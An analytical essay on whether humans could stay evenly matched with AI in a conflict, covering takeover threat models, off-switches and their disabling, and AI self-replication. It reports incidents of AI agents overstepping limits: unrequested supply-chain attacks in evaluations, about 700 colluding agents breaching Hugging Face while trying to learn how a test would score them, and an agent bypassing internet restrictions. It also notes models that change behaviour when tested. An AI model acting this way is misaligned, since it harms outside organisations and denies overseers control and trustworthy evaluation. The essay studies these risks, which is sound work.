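### A gradual rise with warning conflicts

If AI grows stronger more slowly, people may get a warning. An AI with some chance of winning might attack too early, perhaps because it misjudged its strength or expected its developer to replace it. If people won, the attack would give them much clearer evidence of the danger than any laboratory test could.

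Salib and Goldstein think that if AI systems tried and failed to disempower humanity, people would probably unite around the view that sharing the world with such systems was no longer safe, even if the law had given those systems rights. They also suggest that people who had won might wisely decline to build more dangerous AI.

But defeating a weak AI doesn't show that the same defences would hold against a strong one. A government that stopped an AI by disconnecting a few data centres might rely on that method again after a later system had prepared for it. People would also need time to act on the warning. Salib and Goldstein describe legal change as slow and laborious, and if parity lasted only eight months, new laws might arrive after it had ended.

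An AI system that has not attacked may be harmless, or it may be waiting for better odds. The lack of an attack is weaker evidence that the system is harmless when a hostile one would lose little by waiting. Suppose people think a system is as likely to be hostile as not, and that a hostile one would have a 20 percent chance of attacking early. If no early attack comes, the probability that it is hostile falls only from 50 to 44 percent. If a hostile system would instead have an 80 percent chance of attacking early, the probability falls to 17 percent.

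An AI system's harmlessness is only weak evidence that its successor will be harmless. A somewhat more capable version might have different goals, or the same goals and a better opportunity to act on them.

### Whether parity could last

Salib and Goldstein think AI could stay in the moderate range for a long time. In their view, an AI leaves that range only when it can attack people at trivial cost or no longer gains anything from trading with them. To attack at trivial cost, it would need weapons that were cheap to make, left the world's resources intact and worked too fast for people to destroy those resources in response. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful.

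Comparative advantage gives humans leverage but doesn't improve their chances in a war, so humans and AI could trade for a long time but be of comparable strength for a much shorter part of it.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest ways for people to keep up militarily. One is an off-switch that works only some of the time. If the switch has a 30 percent chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise be certain to win, the AI's chance of winning, *p*, can't rise above 0.7 however strong it becomes, so parity could last indefinitely. This holds only if the AI can't use its growing abilities to disable the switch, which is one of the first things a hostile system would try.

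Salib and Goldstein's emergency system for destroying resources that an AI wants could target the production of advanced AI chips. That might hurt AI badly while doing only modest harm to people, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware. AI might also invent technology that helps people keep pace, such as implants that improve human thinking. They hope that humans and AI could eventually resemble two superpowers, each too dangerous for the other to attack.

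If an AI's strength doubled every four months, humanity would have to become eight times stronger every year to keep the same relative strength. People could do that only by using AI themselves, so the outcome would depend on whether that AI was loyal to them.

Hirshleifer gives another reason to doubt that parity would last. Success in a conflict brings resources that help a side win the next one, so one side is likely to end up dominant unless the decisiveness parameter is fairly low. Guerrillas can hold out for decades partly because extra force does little against them. People might survive similarly against an AI that had to search for them, but they would struggle to keep control of cities and industry.

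### Many AIs and many states

So far the calculation has treated AI as one side. Salib and Goldstein think this may be accurate for the first AGI, because millions of copies with the same goals would act as one decision-maker if they could coordinate. They also think the first AGI might attract investment that would otherwise have gone to rivals. LeCun, in an argument that Koçak and colleagues analyse, instead expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody keeps a decisive lead. He also expects people to have AI assistants at least as clever as the systems trying to manipulate them.

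The contest function extends to any number of parties. If humans and ten AI systems are all equally strong and each fights for itself, humans have a 1 in 11 chance of winning. If the ten AIs combine their strength, humans' chance is still 1 in 11 when *m* is 1, but falls to 1 in 1,001 when *m* is 3. When *m* is 0.5, humans have a better chance against the alliance, about 24 percent. Division among AI systems therefore protects humans mainly when superior force is decisive.

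People benefit much more if some of the systems take their side. With four of the ten as allies, humans and their AIs would have five units of strength against six, and a 45 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1. But people would still lose if one hostile AI defeated another. An alliance can also end once the stronger partner no longer needs it, as the Spanish conquests showed.

States complicate the picture further, because each powerful state could have its own AI systems. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would carry three dangers: a state might lose the race, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI altogether. The last two are connected because a government that fears its rivals will be reluctant to shut down the AI it relies on against them, even if that AI has begun to behave suspiciously.

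Humans could go to war with each other before any conflict with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about which of them was ahead. A state that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive lead might consider preventive war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looked like harmless research, and they note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such disbelief makes preventive war less likely, but it also makes a dangerous AI easier to overlook.

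Some experts think no state's lead in AI would last. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence, and other writers who think spies would soon steal any advantage. If these experts are right, several states might stay roughly equal while AI as a whole became much stronger than people.

### What current AI systems can do

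The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50 percent time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a system has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20 percent.

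METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too easy for the newest systems. The January figures implied that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute later calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon that requires success 80 percent of the time.

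From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the time horizon grew at least 270-fold. If time horizons measured strength and *m* were 1, AI's odds of winning a war would have grown by the same factor. But if GPT-4's odds had been one in a million, Mythos Preview's would still be only about 1 in 3,600. To predict when parity will begin, we need to know AI's current strength relative to humans as well as its growth rate.

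Time horizons are a poor measure of strength. A system that fails half the time may be very useful to a programmer who can check its work, but it would be poorly suited to running a secret plan that one mistake could expose. The tasks used to measure time horizons also involve no opponent trying to stop the system.

Cyber evaluations come closer to measuring power, because breaking into computers is one way an AI could escape control or attack people. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack compromises software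 that other people then install, so one success can spread widely.

These results suggest that AI is becoming more capable of serious attacks and doesn't always stay within its instructions. They don't show how often the released version, with its safeguards on, would do the same, or how well it would do against active defenders. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so even a careful test may not reliably show how they behave outside it.

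### How much AI still depends on people

AI is taking over some of the work of building AI. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the numbers need independent confirmation.

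In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they are a reason not to assume that the share of code AI writes is also the share of research it does.

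However much of the research AI does, it also still depends heavily on people for chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest operating site at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. People build and maintain the power stations, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

Self-replication could let an AI survive an order to shut it down, because copies would remain elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could easily spread through the internet, as computer viruses do. But a virus is a small program that runs on almost any machine, whereas the largest AI models need many specialised chips, which are easier to trace. If an AI copied itself to a rented server in a test, that would show it might survive its developer's decision to delete it, though the copy would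 still depend on the people who ran the server.

### Whether people can still stop AI systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them.

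The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

Whether nine days is too long depends on takeoff speed. An AI whose strength doubles every four months grows about 5 percent stronger in that time. One whose strength doubled every week would become nearly two and a half times as strong.

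Rendall and colleagues cite the reports on this incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The breach also shows that hundreds of agents can work together without permission, which makes the assumption that AI systems would coordinate against people somewhat more plausible. But these agents all came from one developer and were taking the same test, so the breach is weak evidence about whether systems with different goals would trust each other. The agents were trying to learn about a score, not to seize power, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they could have won a fight with a government.

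Salib and Goldstein class today's AI as low-power, meaning that people can reliably control it. The breach doesn't mean that current systems have a real chance of defeating humanity, but it does show that "reliably" is too strong a word for systems that can attack another company before their developer knows about it. The ability to switch a system off is of limited use until somebody notices the problem.

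Developers could still halt their own work afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, also halted some testing and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

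According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

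These decisions are encouraging because the companies accepted delay and expense before anything catastrophic had happened. They fit the gradual view, in which small failures prompt people to take more care. But each company chose when to stop and will choose when to resume, and its rivals did not have to stop with it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which gives companies little reason to wait.

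The pauses were also an easy test of control, since the companies were stopping work on computers they ran themselves. Stopping a system that had copied itself to machines its developer didn't know about would be much harder, particularly if a rival government was protecting it.
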